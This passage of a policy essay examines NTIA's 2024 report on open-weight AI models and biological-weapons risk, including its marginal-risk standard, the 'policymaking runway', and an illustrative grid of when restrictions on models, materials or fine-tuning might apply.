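NTIA also set a demanding standard for marginal risk, comparing open models with closed models, existing technology and smaller AI models. It said that before restricting weights, the government should also ask whether future open models would be substantially riskier than those already released. The hackathon could not show that open models met this standard.

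On biological weapons, however, NTIA claimed more than its evidence supported. It wrote that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift" (extra help) compared with information on the internet. The endnote to that sentence cites no experiment, only a "counterpoint" about AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. On the same page, NTIA wrote that the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "remains unclear". That statement fit the evidence in mid-2024 better, because RAND's study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

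NTIA had other reasons for not acting early. Restrictions would hamper research, including research on safety, and might drive investment and talent to more permissive countries. The risks would remain if other countries kept releasing weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have found for open-source software.

NTIA's alternative was to use closed models as an early warning. Open models tend to match the best closed ones within months or years, so the government could test the closed models and prepare for the same abilities to appear in open ones. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". Among commenters, the Center for AI Policy estimated it at around a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI at six months to a year. Meta thought no general estimate was possible.

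This is a good answer to the hackathon paper, because it would let the government act before a dangerous ability reached public weights, without guessing what future models could do. But it works only if somebody runs the tests and the government can respond in time. NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The time available to respond has also shrunk to several months.

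The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was another obstacle to monitoring because it excluded smaller models. Llama-2-70B, the model used in the hackathon, was large enough to count. By April 2024 Meta had released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which was too small to count but beat Llama-2-70B on a number of tests. NTIA recommended that the government consider models' capabilities and several other factors as well as their size.

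### When NTIA would consider restrictions

In an appendix, NTIA illustrated how an agency might decide what to do if AI enabled more people to make a weapon. The agency would ask how much training a person needed to make the weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials were to get. Each combination leads to a set of possible responses:

| Source of materials | Average person | Hobbyist or specialised bachelor's degree | Specialised master's degree | Specialised doctorate |
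|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
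| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

"Models" means restricting both open weights and access to closed models for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting particular materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on customers who fine-tune closed models on biological data, for example.

Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells in NTIA's grid, but never when making the weapon still requires a doctorate. It is the only option when an average person or a hobbyist could make a weapon from heavily regulated materials, presumably because those materials can't be regulated much further. NTIA meant the grid to show how a decision might work and did not propose these thresholds. Elsewhere it wrote that restrictions on access to models should require significant evidence of risk.

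An agency could not have used the hackathon to determine which cell of NTIA's grid applied. The participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, which fits NTIA's categories fairly well. But they spent at most three hours looking for information, whereas the grid depends on who could actually make a weapon. If a model let non-experts make one, as the authors predicted, that model would fall in the columns where NTIA was willing to consider restricting weights. NTIA and the authors worried about much the same event, but NTIA wanted stronger evidence that it would happen.

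NTIA did not recommend catastrophe liability or compulsory insurance. Its closest recommendation was that the government encourage and, where appropriate, require independent or government audits of certain closed models. Under this plan, a bad audit result could lead the government to intervene but would not raise insurance premiums.

### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but concern about AI and biological weapons continued. Li and colleagues open their paper by citing the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls for investigation into whether AI could help malicious actors develop biological and other weapons. The plan also encourages developers to release open-weight models. NTIA had recommended a similar combination a year earlier.
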